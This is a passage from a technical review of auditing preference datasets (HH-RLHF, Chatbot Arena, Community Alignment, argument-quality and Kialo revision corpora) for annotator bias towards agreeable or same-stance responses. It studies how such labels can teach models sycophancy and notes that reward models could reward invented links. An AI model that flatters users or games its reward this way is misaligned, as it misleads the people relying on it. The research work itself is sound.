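The last column is calculated from the others. For HH-RLHF, it is 35.5 divided by the sum of 35.5 and 24.9. It excludes ties, where the grader put both responses on the same step, because we can't tell from those pairs whether the annotator would have chosen a more agreeable response. The gap includes ties in its denominator, so it shrinks as they become more common.

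With ties excluded, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena look the same, so the two-point difference between their gaps comes from the number of ties. Community Alignment differs from both. If only 39.6% of its pairs had tied, as in HH-RLHF, its gap would have been about +3 points, still far below +10.6. Language does not seem to explain the difference either, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was +0.7.

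The gap is useful for showing how much chosen and rejected responses differ in agreement across the whole dataset. The share among untied pairs is closer to what a stance audit is meant to measure, because it shows how annotators chose when the two responses differed in agreement.

Ties matter even more for the flag that marks inappropriate agreement. In at least 80% of pairs, both responses or neither carried it. With these ties included, the chosen response carried the flag more often than the rejected one by only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. When exactly one response was flagged, annotators chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

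The grader also checked for the opposite error, challenging a claim that deserves support. Chosen responses made this error less often than rejected ones in all three datasets, with gaps of −2.5 points in HH-RLHF, −4.1 in Chatbot Arena and −0.7 in Community Alignment. Part of the preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

### Splitting the pairs by validity

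If annotators rewarded agreement only because it was correct, the gap should be large for valid claims and should vanish or turn negative for invalid ones. The results depend on the dataset and the subject of the claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
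| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. HH-RLHF fits this conclusion fairly well, with a gap of 14.5 points on valid factual claims and only 3.4 on invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena fits it less well because its largest gap in the table, +23.4 points, is for invalid moral claims, where the assistant should have pushed back.

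Some of these cells may be small, since the researchers report any cell with more than 100 pairs. If m and l are the shares of pairs in which the chosen response is more and less agreeable, the standard error of the gap for N independent pairs is √((m + l − (m − l)²) / N). With 100 pairs, half of them tied, the 95% margin is about ±14 points. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of +23.4 even in a cell that small, though the largest gap among many cells will tend to be an overestimate. The true gap for Community Alignment, measured at −2.3, could easily be zero.

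Breaking down the results for Community Alignment's annotators in the United States by type of claim also complicates the conclusion. Their gap was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and +3.4 on valid ones. On contested claims about the user's own character or abilities, it was −14.2, so these annotators tended to choose the response that challenged the user more. These gaps come from 375, 852 and 267 comparisons respectively, but groups of comparisons share a chosen response, so they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. The pattern is too irregular to support a general statement about what American annotators reward.

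The gap also varied with the user's manner. In Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points on valid claims when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 13.4 when the user seemed open to it. On invalid claims from open users, it was −3.5. Annotators there apparently accepted a correction more readily when the user had invited one. This did not hold in HH-RLHF, where the corresponding gap for invalid claims was +6.7.

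Validity labels can separate warranted from unwarranted agreement only when there is a fact to check. Evidence doesn't settle which side the assistant should endorse on a contested moral question, and a stance confound is most harmful on such questions. Annotators tended to prefer responses that leaned towards the user on contested moral claims, with gaps of +14.7 in HH-RLHF and +19.6 in Chatbot Arena. To judge whether those choices were right or wrong, the developer has to decide before the audit what the assistant should do on disputed questions.

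### How reliable the grader is

Every number in these tables depends on a language model's grading of the responses. To test this grader, the researchers labelled 299 responses for inappropriate agreement, with three authors judging each one and discussing their disagreements. The grader matched the majority on 275 of them, or 92%. It flagged all 131 responses that the majority considered inappropriate and wrongly flagged 24 others. On a further 99 examples with labels that experts had agreed on, it matched 92.9%.

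These tests cover only the yes-or-no flag, not the seven-step scale that produced the +10.6, +8.6 and +1.5. On the 99 expert examples, many of the remaining errors were between neighbouring steps, such as implicit and explicit validation. Such an error may leave the flag unchanged but turn a tie into a win.

Comparison with other graders shows the same weakness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two more language models grade many of the same pairs. Any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more validating, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. Yet all three graders found a positive gap in every dataset, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment.

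This combination is much stronger evidence for the direction of the average effect than for the label on any single pair, so a developer shouldn't use one grader's labels to delete individual pairs as sycophantic. Results for small cells are also less reliable than the totals because they average over fewer errors.

Random errors by the grader would make the effect look smaller than it is. If annotators really chose the more agreeable response in 65% of untied pairs, and the grader identified that response correctly 80% of the time, the audit would report 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59%. Errors that favour the chosen response would make the effect look larger. If the grader mistakes fluent or friendly writing for validation, and annotators like such writing, the audit will show a preference for agreement that may not exist. A second language model can make the same mistake, so part of the check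 should use human labels of which response in a pair agrees more.

### Why the two studies support different conclusions

Sharma and colleagues concluded that preference data encourages sycophancy, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that their results weaken the idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The two studies' measurements on HH-RLHF are much closer than these conclusions suggest. In the first study, the strongest features raised a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56% when the other features were equal. In the second, the more agreeable response won 59% of untied pairs, without adjustment for other features. The features are not identical, but both studies found that annotators favor agreement, though not overwhelmingly.

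The disagreement is about what a modest preference for agreement means. The regression adjusts for truthfulness, so its result is not simply a preference for true statements. But GPT-4's judgments of truthfulness contain errors, so the adjustment removes only part of the effect of truthfulness. If users in HH-RLHF are mostly right, some of the reward for being correct would still appear as a reward for agreeing with them. The later study separates valid from invalid claims to address this, but it does not adjust the gaps it reports for length, clarity, completeness or tone, so a response that challenges the user may lose because it is curt.

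A better audit would combine the two approaches. Let a be +1 if response A agrees more with the user, −1 if B does and 0 if they tie, and let u be 1 if the user's claim calls for correction and 0 if agreement is warranted. The model of the choice becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + αₙφₙ + βa + γua)

where the φ terms are now the features other than agreement. The weight β measures the reward for warranted agreement, and β + γ measures the reward for unwarranted agreement. A positive β with β + γ at or below zero would support the more reassuring reading. If both were positive, annotators would be rewarding agreement even where it misleads. Contested claims need a weight of their own, since neither value of u describes them. Neither study fitted this model.

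Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may learn to associate agreement in general with reward, even if the labels reward only warranted agreement. They suggest checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training and reweighting the data where necessary. They audited the labels without training a model on them, so they did not test whether this helps.

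### The annotator's own stance is still missing

Both studies measure agreement with the user, which can differ greatly from agreement with the annotator. Suppose annotators choose the response on their own side 70% of the time and ignore the user's view. If they share the user's view in 65% of cases, the response that agrees with the user wins 56% of the time (0.65 × 70% + 0.35 × 30%). An audit would find a six-point effect of agreeing with the user, when the cause is a twenty-point effect of agreeing with the annotator. If annotators shared the user's view only half the time, the audit would find no effect, even though every annotator still favoured her own side.

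The small gap in Community Alignment therefore does not show that its annotators ignored stance. They may have judged more carefully, or their opinions may have varied enough to cancel out when measured against users' claims. The two explanations have different consequences for a developer who wants to reuse the labels on a topic where the annotators mostly agree.

HH-RLHF presents a different difficulty because its annotators were asked to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. This gives them a reason to adopt the user's view for the task, so their choices don't show whether they also hold that view.

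Selecting pairs by the user's claims also removes neutral prompts, where annotators can still favour responses that share their views. For these prompts, the audit would have to label the stance of each response directly and combine these labels with a survey of the annotators, or at least check whether annotators prefer one side more often than the quality of its responses would explain.

### Controlling for quality with imperfect measures

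That last check depends on a trustworthy measure of quality. Separate human ratings of accuracy can be included in the regression, but they can be distorted too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by telling language models to answer in either an assertive or a cautious style. Crowdworkers, who could not see those instructions, were told to check each response using Wikipedia or Google and mark whether it contained factual errors. The researchers then carefully examined a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

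| Style of response | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Unmodified | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the reverse of the researchers' order. They found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. The researchers served as the experts, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the difference in length doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious responses than in the unmodified ones.

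This matters for a stance audit because agreement and assertiveness can occur together. "You're right, rent control reduces supply" sounds surer than a reply that weighs the evidence. If annotators overlook mistakes in confident writing, their ratings will overstate its accuracy, and a regression that controls for those ratings will attribute some of the effect of tone to quality. Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, although they could not tell which caused the other.

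Asking about each quality separately did not make the ratings independent. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a general impression that influenced their specific ratings. An annotator who dislikes a response's stance could do the same, in which case her accuracy rating would already contain the bias that the audit is meant to measure.

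Labels from a language model don't depend on the annotator's opinion, but they may still depend on whether the response agrees with the user. If GPT-4 tends to call a response more relevant when the response accepts the user's premise, the relevance label would capture part of the effect of agreement, and controlling for relevance would make agreement look less important. Even when the labels are accurate, the effects of correlated features are hard to separate. In the analysis by Sharma and colleagues, the estimated weights for explicit and implicit agreement had a correlation of about −0.3, so raising one weight and lowering the other would fit the data almost as well. They therefore reported the combined effect, which can be estimated more precisely than either part.

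Unrecorded features are harder to deal with. One check is to remove a known feature, refit the regression, and see how much the estimates change. When Sharma and colleagues did this, the main trends held. But the check is informative about unrecorded features only if they resemble the recorded ones. A response that agrees with the user might also answer the question she had in mind, use her vocabulary in the right technical sense, or leave out a tedious warning. A regression can predict choices with 71.3% accuracy even if agreement is a proxy for something that usually accompanies it.

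## Collecting comparisons between responses with the same stance

If annotators favour responses on their own side, a developer can show them two responses on the same side, so that preference applies equally to both. A same-stance pair is two texts that take the same position on the same question, such as two arguments for rent control. Researchers who study argument quality have collected about 30,000 of these pairs since 2016. They used short arguments by human writers, but a developer could use the same design for chatbot responses.

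### Why the stance term cancels

Let q(y) be the quality of response y and t(y) its stance, with +1 for pro, −1 for con and 0 for neutral. Let s be the annotator's own stance, +1 or −1. The utilities in the 80/20 illustration then have the form

u(y) = q(y) + s · t(y)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two utilities:

u(A) − u(B) = q(A) − q(B) + s · (t(A) − t(B))

If A and B take the same stance, the last term is zero and only the difference in quality remains. Suppose both argue the pro side and A is better by 0.5. A pro annotator adds 1 to both responses and a con annotator subtracts 1 from both, so each chooses A with probability 62.2%. The pooled win rate is therefore 62.2% for any mix of annotators, and the reward model recovers the correct gap of 0.5. When a pro response was compared with a neutral one, even an evenly divided pool gave an estimate that was too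 small.

The two responses must also support their side equally strongly. If t is 1 for A but only 0.5 for a more hesitant B, pro annotators choose A 73% of the time and con annotators 50%. The 80/20 pool then gives A a lead of 0.78 instead of 0.5. Sorting responses into pro and con does not prevent this error, so someone also has to grade how strongly each response supports its side.

### How researchers built the datasets

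Most of the evidence on this design comes from three studies. *Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) collected only pairwise comparisons. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) collected both pairwise comparisons and ratings of single arguments. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) collected ratings of single arguments and used same-stance pairs to check them.

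| Study and task | Items | Length of each text | Question for annotators | Annotators per item | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and Gurevych, pairs | 16,927 | 10–110 words | Which argument is more convincing? | 5 | Not reported |
| Toledo and colleagues, pairs | 14,000 | 8–36 words | Which would most people prefer? | 15–17 | 0.42 |
| Toledo and colleagues, single arguments | 6,257 | 8–36 words | Would you recommend it to a friend preparing a speech? | 15–17 | 0.10 |
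| Gretz and colleagues, single arguments | 30,497 | 35–210 characters | Would you recommend it to a friend preparing a speech? | 10 | 0.12 |

Habernal and Gurevych took arguments from 16 debates on two websites and treated each side of a debate as a separate topic, for 32 topics in total. They sampled 25 to 35 arguments per topic and formed every pair within it, so both arguments in a pair took the same side. Workers could call a pair equal, and they had to write a reason for each decision. The researchers read these reasons and rejected 1,161 of about 85,000 judgments, for example because a worker had copied text or argued for a position. The project cost $5,520, or about 33 cents per pair.

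They then used MACE, a statistical model that estimates the correct labels and each worker's reliability from the workers' labels, to drop the most uncertain 5% of pairs. For a stricter dataset of 11,650 pairs, they also removed ties and pairs that created a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They measured human performance in a pilot study and report that the best-ranked worker on each pair matched the estimated label 93.5% of the time. This figure probably overstates human performance, because MACE gives the most weight to the workers it ranks highly when it estimates the labels.

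Toledo and colleagues collected arguments from debate clubs and audiences at public experiments. They chose pairs in which at least 80% of annotators agreed on each argument's stance, the arguments' individual ratings differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their lengths differed by no more than 20%. After removing unreliable annotators, they kept the 9,100 pairs on which at least 70% of the remaining annotators agreed. New annotations of 500 of these pairs a few months later correlated with the originals at 0.81. The pair labels were also transitive in 96.2% of the 892 triplets that could be checked.

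The wording of the question about pairs could introduce its own bias. Annotators had to predict which argument most people would prefer. This may discourage them from following their own opinions, but it also encourages them to reproduce what they think the majority likes.

Gretz and colleagues asked each contributor to write one argument for and one against a given proposal, across 71 topics. Having the same people write for both sides stops one side from attracting all the better writers, although contributors may still try harder for the side they believe in. Toledo and colleagues let contributors submit as many arguments as they liked on either side, and received 355 for information privacy laws but only 93 against. This gives 62,835 possible same-side pairs for the laws and 4,278 against. Sampling these pairs at random would yield about 15 for the laws for each one against, so it is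 safer to fix the number of pairs per side in advance.

### Why single ratings do not give the same protection

When an annotator rates a single text, there is no second text to cancel the effect of its stance. Suppose an annotator recommends an argument with probability σ(q + s · t). Two equally good arguments with q = 0, one on each side, would be recommended by 64% and 36% of the 80/20 pool. The ratings would still rank arguments on the same side correctly, because every annotator is more likely to recommend a better argument.

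To avoid annotator bias, Gretz and colleagues checked their scores only by comparing arguments on the same side of a topic. They had seven annotators compare the arguments and discarded pairs on which fewer than 70% agreed. Annotators preferred the higher-scoring argument in 66% of the remaining pairs when the scores differed by 0.25 or less, and in 90% when they differed by between 0.5 and 0.75. These results support using the scores to rank arguments on the same side, but not to compare an argument for a proposal with one against it.

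Those figures come from a scoring method that gives each annotator a weight based on how often she agrees with the others:

Score = total weight of annotators who said yes / total weight of all annotators

Weighting annotators by how much they agree with others reduces the influence of careless workers, but it could also reduce the influence of people with minority opinions. If the same 20% of annotators take the unpopular side on many topics and let their stance affect their ratings, they will agree less with the rest and receive less weight. Quality control would then increase the stance effect.

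The table's comparison between a kappa of 0.42 for pairs and 0.10 for single arguments favours pairs, because Toledo and colleagues selected pairs with a likely winner and removed annotators whose pair labels agreed too little with other people's. For a fairer comparison, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators label 720 items from Anthropic's preference data in both formats. Kappa for which response was better was 0.38 when derived from single ratings and 0.40 when annotators chose directly. The same person gave the same answer (A, B or no preference) in both formats only 60% of the time. Since the pair format may not make labels more reliable, the main reason to collect same-stance pairs is that they cancel the stance term.

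### Whether telling annotators to ignore their stance works

Toledo and colleagues told annotators who rated single arguments to disregard their own opinion, and Gretz and colleagues gave a similar instruction. Habernal and Gurevych told workers to be objective and not to judge whether the proposition was true. None of these studies had a comparison group without the instruction, so they do not show whether it had any effect. Habernal and Gurevych doubted that people can consciously set aside fundamental beliefs, such as those about faith and sexuality, and chose same-stance pairs partly for that reason.

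Experiments on reasoning give some idea of what to expect. *Debiasing by instruction* examined belief bias, the tendency to accept an invalid conclusion because it is believable. In the first of its three experiments, the bias persisted even though the instructions stressed that a conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises. An earlier experiment by Newstead and colleagues was more encouraging. These experiments used syllogisms, which have a correct answer, whereas annotators comparing two essays have no such check on their judgment.

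In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that asking people to consider possibilities that conflicted with their beliefs reduced bias in how they evaluated evidence about social issues. It worked better than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Annotation guidelines might get a similar benefit by asking, "Would you have judged this reasoning the same way if it had supported the other side?" This question would slow down each comparison, and its effect on preference labels is unknown.

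A developer could test whether the instruction works by giving it to a random half of the annotators. All the annotators would label mixed-stance pairs on topics where the developer knows their views. If the instruction works, those who received it should choose their own side less often than the others. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% with 80% power takes about 1,500 independent labels in each group, and more if annotators' judgments are correlated.

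### When cancellation fails

The derivation assumes that stance adds a fixed amount to each response's score and doesn't change how much quality matters. But people look harder for flaws in arguments they oppose, so a difference in quality may matter more to them when they disagree with both texts. Suppose annotators give quality a weight of 0.5 when they agree with both texts and 1.5 when they disagree with both. The better text leads by 0.5 in quality, and the pool is again 80% pro.

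| Pair | Better text's win rate among pro annotators | Among con annotators | In the whole pool | Estimated gap in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pro texts | 56.2% | 67.9% | 58.6% | 0.35 |
| Two con texts | 67.9% | 56.2% | 65.6% | 0.64 |

The better text wins on both sides, so the order within each pair is correct. But a reward model fitted to these results will give the same difference in quality a score gap nearly twice as large between con texts as between pro texts. A language model trained on those scores would gain less reward for improving a weak pro argument than for improving an equally weak con argument.

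The weights in this example are invented, and no study of same-stance pairs has estimated them. With an evenly divided panel, they would produce a 62.1% win rate on both sides and an estimated gap of 0.49. The panel's composition therefore still matters when the responses in a pair share a stance.

### Choosing and assigning annotators

Habernal and Gurevych let workers state their own views on the topics. Sixty-six percent had none, 20% agreed with the side the arguments took and 14% disagreed. The researchers concluded that there should be no systematic bias. The large undecided group supports this, but the percentages are averages over 32 topics, so workers on any one topic could still have leaned heavily to one side.

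Balancing the panel requires screening people on each topic, since a panel with equal numbers for and against rent control may be lopsided on abortion. If 80% of the population is pro and 20% is con, finding 100 con annotators means screening about 500 people. The alternative is to keep the original panel and give con labels more weight. With 800 pro and 200 con labels, each con label must count four times as much as each pro label for the two sides to have equal influence. The result is only about as precise as 640 equally weighted labels.

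Either approach requires a record of each annotator's stance. The developer can also use this record to check whether cancellation works, by comparing how pro and con annotators label the same pairs. If their win rates match, there is no sign that the two groups weigh quality differently, while a pattern like the one in the table would show that they do. *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) describes an earlier finding by Hube and colleagues that crowd workers with strong opinions produced biased annotations. It also describes an approach that uses workers' opinions to measure such bias. Keeping the record has drawbacks, since political views are sensitive personal information and the survey has to take place well before or after the labelling.

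Developers should also assign prompts to annotators at random, so that people's choice of topics does not undo the balance. Some annotators will then judge subjects they know little about, and they may treat a response's confidence or length as a sign of quality. Random assignment also rules out having users label responses to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena does.

### Matching length and accuracy

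Once stance no longer distinguishes two responses, annotators may rely on other superficial differences, such as length. Toledo and colleagues tested a rule that predicts the winner from length alone. It was right for 76% of the strict pairs from Habernal and Gurevych, as accurate as the neural network they had trained on the task, but for only 55% of the length-matched pairs. Length may still reflect something useful, because in their written reasons the workers tended to favour arguments with more information. Matching on length removes some of that difference in information along with the padding.

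In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to match both length and correctness in 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the generated responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the dataset if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no large length difference or similar problem.

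Four conventional reward models, which output a score directly, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average. Three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning first, averaged 64.6% across both languages. The best of these three reached 81.8% in English, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. This result suggests that the labels contain a pattern a model can learn, so noise alone does not explain why the conventional models did little better than chance.

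Two of the conventional models have identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error, but leaving out one of them raises the average only to 53.5%. The length matching is a more serious problem. In English, the standard deviation of length was 1,802 for preferred texts and 593 for rejected ones. The difference in length within pairs must then have a standard deviation of at least 1,209, so many pairs differed considerably in length. The researchers also did not match stance, although their categories include argumentative essays and debate scripts.

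The results still give a reason not to assume that a reward model trained on ordinary preference labels can judge quality when responses contain no errors. However, labels on pairs matched for accuracy cannot train a reward model to score more accurate responses higher, so a developer who wants this also needs comparisons in which accuracy varies.

Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree can also change what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate model on held-out comparisons, and the set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate. The most accurate model's scores correlated more strongly with expert ratings of coherence than those of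 the model trained on high-agreement pairs (0.54 against 0.35), but less strongly with ratings of factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75). The 70% threshold that Toledo and colleagues used could similarly favour the kinds of quality that are easiest to agree on.

### Different arguments for the same side

Two texts can take the same position for reasons that appeal to different people. Toledo and colleagues give the example of two arguments for abandoning vegetarianism. One is that vegetarians find it harder to eat a balanced diet. The other is that animals deserve fewer rights than humans, so people may put their own enjoyment above animals' suffering. Someone who avoids vegetarian food for health reasons may accept the second argument's conclusion but find its premise repugnant.

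For an annotator with beliefs b about the points that each text raises, the difference in utility becomes

u(A) − u(B) = q(A) − q(B) + b(A) − b(B)

Comparing responses with the same stance cancels the effect of annotators' agreement with that stance, but not the effect of their other beliefs. If most of the panel cares more about health than about the status of animals, annotators can prefer the health argument even when its reasoning is weaker. Balancing the panel between supporters and opponents of vegetarianism would not fix this, because people on the same side can disagree about which premises matter.

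*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) includes thousands of arguments from the collection by Gretz and colleagues, labeled with the human values behind them. A developer could use such labels to pair arguments that share both a stance and the values they appeal to. But requiring both leaves fewer pairs to choose from, and two arguments that appeal to security may still rest on different factual claims.

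Responses with the same stance can also differ in how much they concede to the other side. In *Myside bias in thinking about abortion* (1995), most students rated one-sided notes higher than notes that covered both sides, even when the one-sided notes opposed their own view. An annotator with that preference would penalize a response for admitting a serious objection.

Some judgments that depend on an annotator's beliefs may belong in the label. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists the dimensions that researchers have rated in argument datasets, and several datasets include acceptability alongside clarity and relevance. An annotator can hardly decide whether a premise is acceptable without consulting her own beliefs. To measure clarity or the strength of the reasoning separately from those beliefs, a developer has to compare texts that make the same points.

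## Comparing an original text with its human revision

A revision pair, which consists of a text and an edited version of it, is a simple way to get two texts that make the same points. If the editor only corrects the grammar or makes a sentence clearer, both versions discuss the same topic, take the same side and rest on the same premises. A same-stance pair cancels only the effect of an annotator's agreement with the conclusion, while a revision pair also cancels the effect of agreement with the reasons.

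The label for a revision pair can come from the edit history. People usually edit a text to improve it, so a researcher can assume the later version is better without asking anyone to compare the two. This makes very large datasets affordable. But the labels then reflect what editors consider an improvement, which may depend on their opinions.

### The Kialo corpus

Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Learning From Revisions*, built the first large corpus of this kind from Kialo, a website where users debate a thesis through short claims for and against it. Any user can suggest an edit to a claim. The debate's moderators accept or reject it, and they can record the reason. One accepted edit, recorded as a clarification, changed "Dogs can help disabled people function better" to "Dogs can help disabled people to navigate the world better".

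The researchers collected all 1,628 debates on the site up to June 2020 and found 124,312 claims that users had revised at least once. The successive versions of a claim form a revision chain. An invented chain might look like this:

1. Rent control reduce the supply of homes.
2. Rent control reduces the supply of homes.
3. Rent control reduces the number of homes that landlords offer to tenants.
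4. The same sentence as version 3, with a link to a study of the housing market.

This chain contains three pairs of consecutive versions. If each version is better than the one before it, it is also better than every earlier one, which adds three more pairs (1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 4). The corpus has 210,222 consecutive pairs, and adding the implied pairs brings the total to 377,659.

A claim with n revisions yields n consecutive pairs but n(n + 1)/2 pairs in total, so claims with long histories have more influence in the full set. The published counts imply that the 2,008 claims with six or more revisions, 1.6% of all claims, supply about 8% of the consecutive pairs and 20% of the full set. These may well be the claims that users argue about most. The extra pairs raised the best model's accuracy only from 77.4% to 77.7%, because they recombine versions that the consecutive pairs already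 contain. A developer could leave out the extra pairs or limit the number from each text.

### How often the later version is better

To test the labels' assumption that revisions improve claims, two of the researchers judged 315 revisions. They agreed that 292 (93%) were improvements, 8 had no effect and 6 made the claim worse, and they disagreed about the other 9. Cohen's kappa was 0.75, well above the figure for the same-stance pairs that Toledo and colleagues collected, although Toledo and colleagues used crowdworkers as annotators.

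The 93% result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two judges had designed the study and were asked whether the revision helped, which told them which version came later. The sample of 120 clarifications, 100 corrections of typos or grammar and 95 edits to links also differs from the corpus. Edits to links make up 30% of the sample but 9% of the consecutive pairs. More than a quarter of the pairs in the corpus have no recorded reason, and the sample includes none of those. Moderators may have left the reason blank for routine improvements or for edits that were hard to describe, so the true share of improvements could be higher or lower.

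### What the baselines rule out

Skitalinskaya and colleagues then trained several models to pick the later of two versions. They kept all versions of a claim together in either the training or the test data, so that no model was tested on a claim it had seen in training. They also presented each pair in both orders, so that a version's position did not indicate whether it was the later one. In a harder test, they withheld one of 20 debate categories, such as religion or economics, from training and tested the model on it.

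| What the model uses | Accuracy, familiar categories | Accuracy, unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| The length of each version | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Only one of the two versions | 59.8% | 58.9% |
| A simple summary of the words in both versions, and their length | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| The full text of both versions (best model) | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The length rule always picks the longer version, and its low score shows that editors did more than add words. Length is a much weaker clue here than in the strict same-stance pairs from Habernal and Gurevych.

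The model that is given only one version tests whether that version alone is enough to predict the answer. An early draft might be full of spelling mistakes, for example, or a finished claim might have a typical format. Such clues exist, but they explain less than half of the best model's advantage over guessing. The unseen categories test whether the model has memorized which words moderators prefer in debates on a particular subject. It loses less than one point there, which suggests that most of what it learned applies across topics.

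The poor result with a single version doesn't necessarily apply to reward models, even though they also score one text at a time. Deciding whether a lone claim is a draft or a finished version requires a standard that works across all claims, whereas a reward model only has to score the revision above the original, so anything the two versions share cancels. The study's closest test of this used a model trained to score each version of a claim, then ranked the versions by score. In unseen categories, the latest version came first for 80% of claims, compared with 42% for a random order.

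### Which kind of quality the model learns

The best model's accuracy depended heavily on what the editor had done. One researcher also noted which of 15 established dimensions of argument quality each of the 315 sampled revisions improved.

| Kind of edit | Accuracy of the best model | Improvements most associated with this kind of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Added or corrected links | 89.3% | Cogency (correlation 0.65) and sufficient support (0.62) |
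| Corrected typos or grammar | 83.6% | Acceptability to the audience (0.42) and clarity (0.35) |
| Clarified the claim | 69.7% | Relevance (0.44) and acceptability (0.38) of the reasons |

The model was most accurate where the improvement was easiest to see. It can detect a new link without checking whether the source supports the claim, or a spelling correction without processing the argument. Clarifications depend more on meaning, and the model was wrong on three in ten of them. Its overall accuracy of 77.7% therefore reflects presentation more than reasoning. Skitalinskaya and colleagues likewise conclude that Kialo's revisions mainly improve the general form of a claim.

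This matters if a developer uses the scores to train a language model. A reward model that has learned to give higher scores to text with links would also reward irrelevant or invented links, and best-of-N selection would pick responses that contain them. Leaving links out of the training pairs, or including pairs in which the added link is bad, should reduce the problem.

Even a small edit can affect how readers with different opinions see a text. One revision in the corpus, recorded as a typo or grammar correction, replaced "African American soldiers" with "Black soldiers". Both versions make the same point, but some readers have views about which term is right, so the effect of readers' opinions may not cancel exactly when the versions are compared.

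Accuracy also changed with the number of revisions between two versions. It rose from 76.2% for consecutive versions to 81.0% for versions four revisions apart, as one would expect if small improvements add up. It fell to 74.9% at six or more revisions, which the researchers suggest is because they had too few such cases. Edit wars are another possible cause. If one user changes a claim and another changes it back, the edit order ranks version 2 above version 1 but below version 3, which is identical to version 1.

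### Who edits, and what nobody edits

In *To Revise or Not to Revise*, Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth (2023) removed chains with such reversals, which left 121,504 of 124,312. They wanted a model to predict whether a single claim needed revision, so they also needed examples of claims that did not. Candidates include the last version in a chain and claims that nobody has ever edited. But users may have left a claim alone because it was good or because they never noticed it.

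The researchers added 86,482 unedited claims to the corpus, excluding any that users revised in the six months after the original data collection. This removes claims that were waiting for an edit, but not those in abandoned debates. On the combined data, the best model correctly classified whether a claim needed revision 67.1% of the time, or 68.6% when its input also included the claim that the first one supported or opposed.

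The task is difficult partly because the last few versions of a claim are often nearly equal in quality. In another experiment, the researchers took claims with long histories and trained models to tell the final version from an earlier one. Accuracy was 53.8%, barely above chance, when the earlier version was one revision away, and 65.6% when it was four revisions away. The model trained on versions four revisions apart had only 11,462 examples, yet it nearly matched the 65.8% that a model trained on the full dataset scored on the same test. A smaller set of substantial revisions may therefore be more useful for training than a much larger set of final touches. However, four rounds of editing are more likely than one to change what a text claims.

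Unedited text is safest to use in a reward model as the starting point for a revision. Treating it as a high-quality example could teach the model that claims users ignored are good ones. This error would also depend on stance if users ignore claims for an unpopular position or correct them more harshly than other claims.

Skitalinskaya and Wachsmuth recognize that the opinions of users and moderators may influence which edits they make and accept. Their analysis compares debate topics rather than editors, so it does not measure this influence directly. Accuracy ranged from 63.6% on justice to 69.1% on Europe. Withholding a topic from training reduced accuracy most for religion, from 67.5% to 63.4%. They could not tell whether some topics are inherently harder or attract editors with less expertise, who make worse revisions.

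A model can also be equally accurate on every topic while its training labels reflect different standards for the two sides. Suppose moderators who support rent control favor edits that add evidence to claims for it and edits that add qualifications ("in some cities", "may") to claims against it. Each revision could be a reasonable improvement, but a reward model trained on them would still learn to reward evidence on one side and caution on the other. Kialo marks each claim as pro or con, so a researcher could check for this pattern by counting the kinds of edits accepted on each side, but neither study did so.

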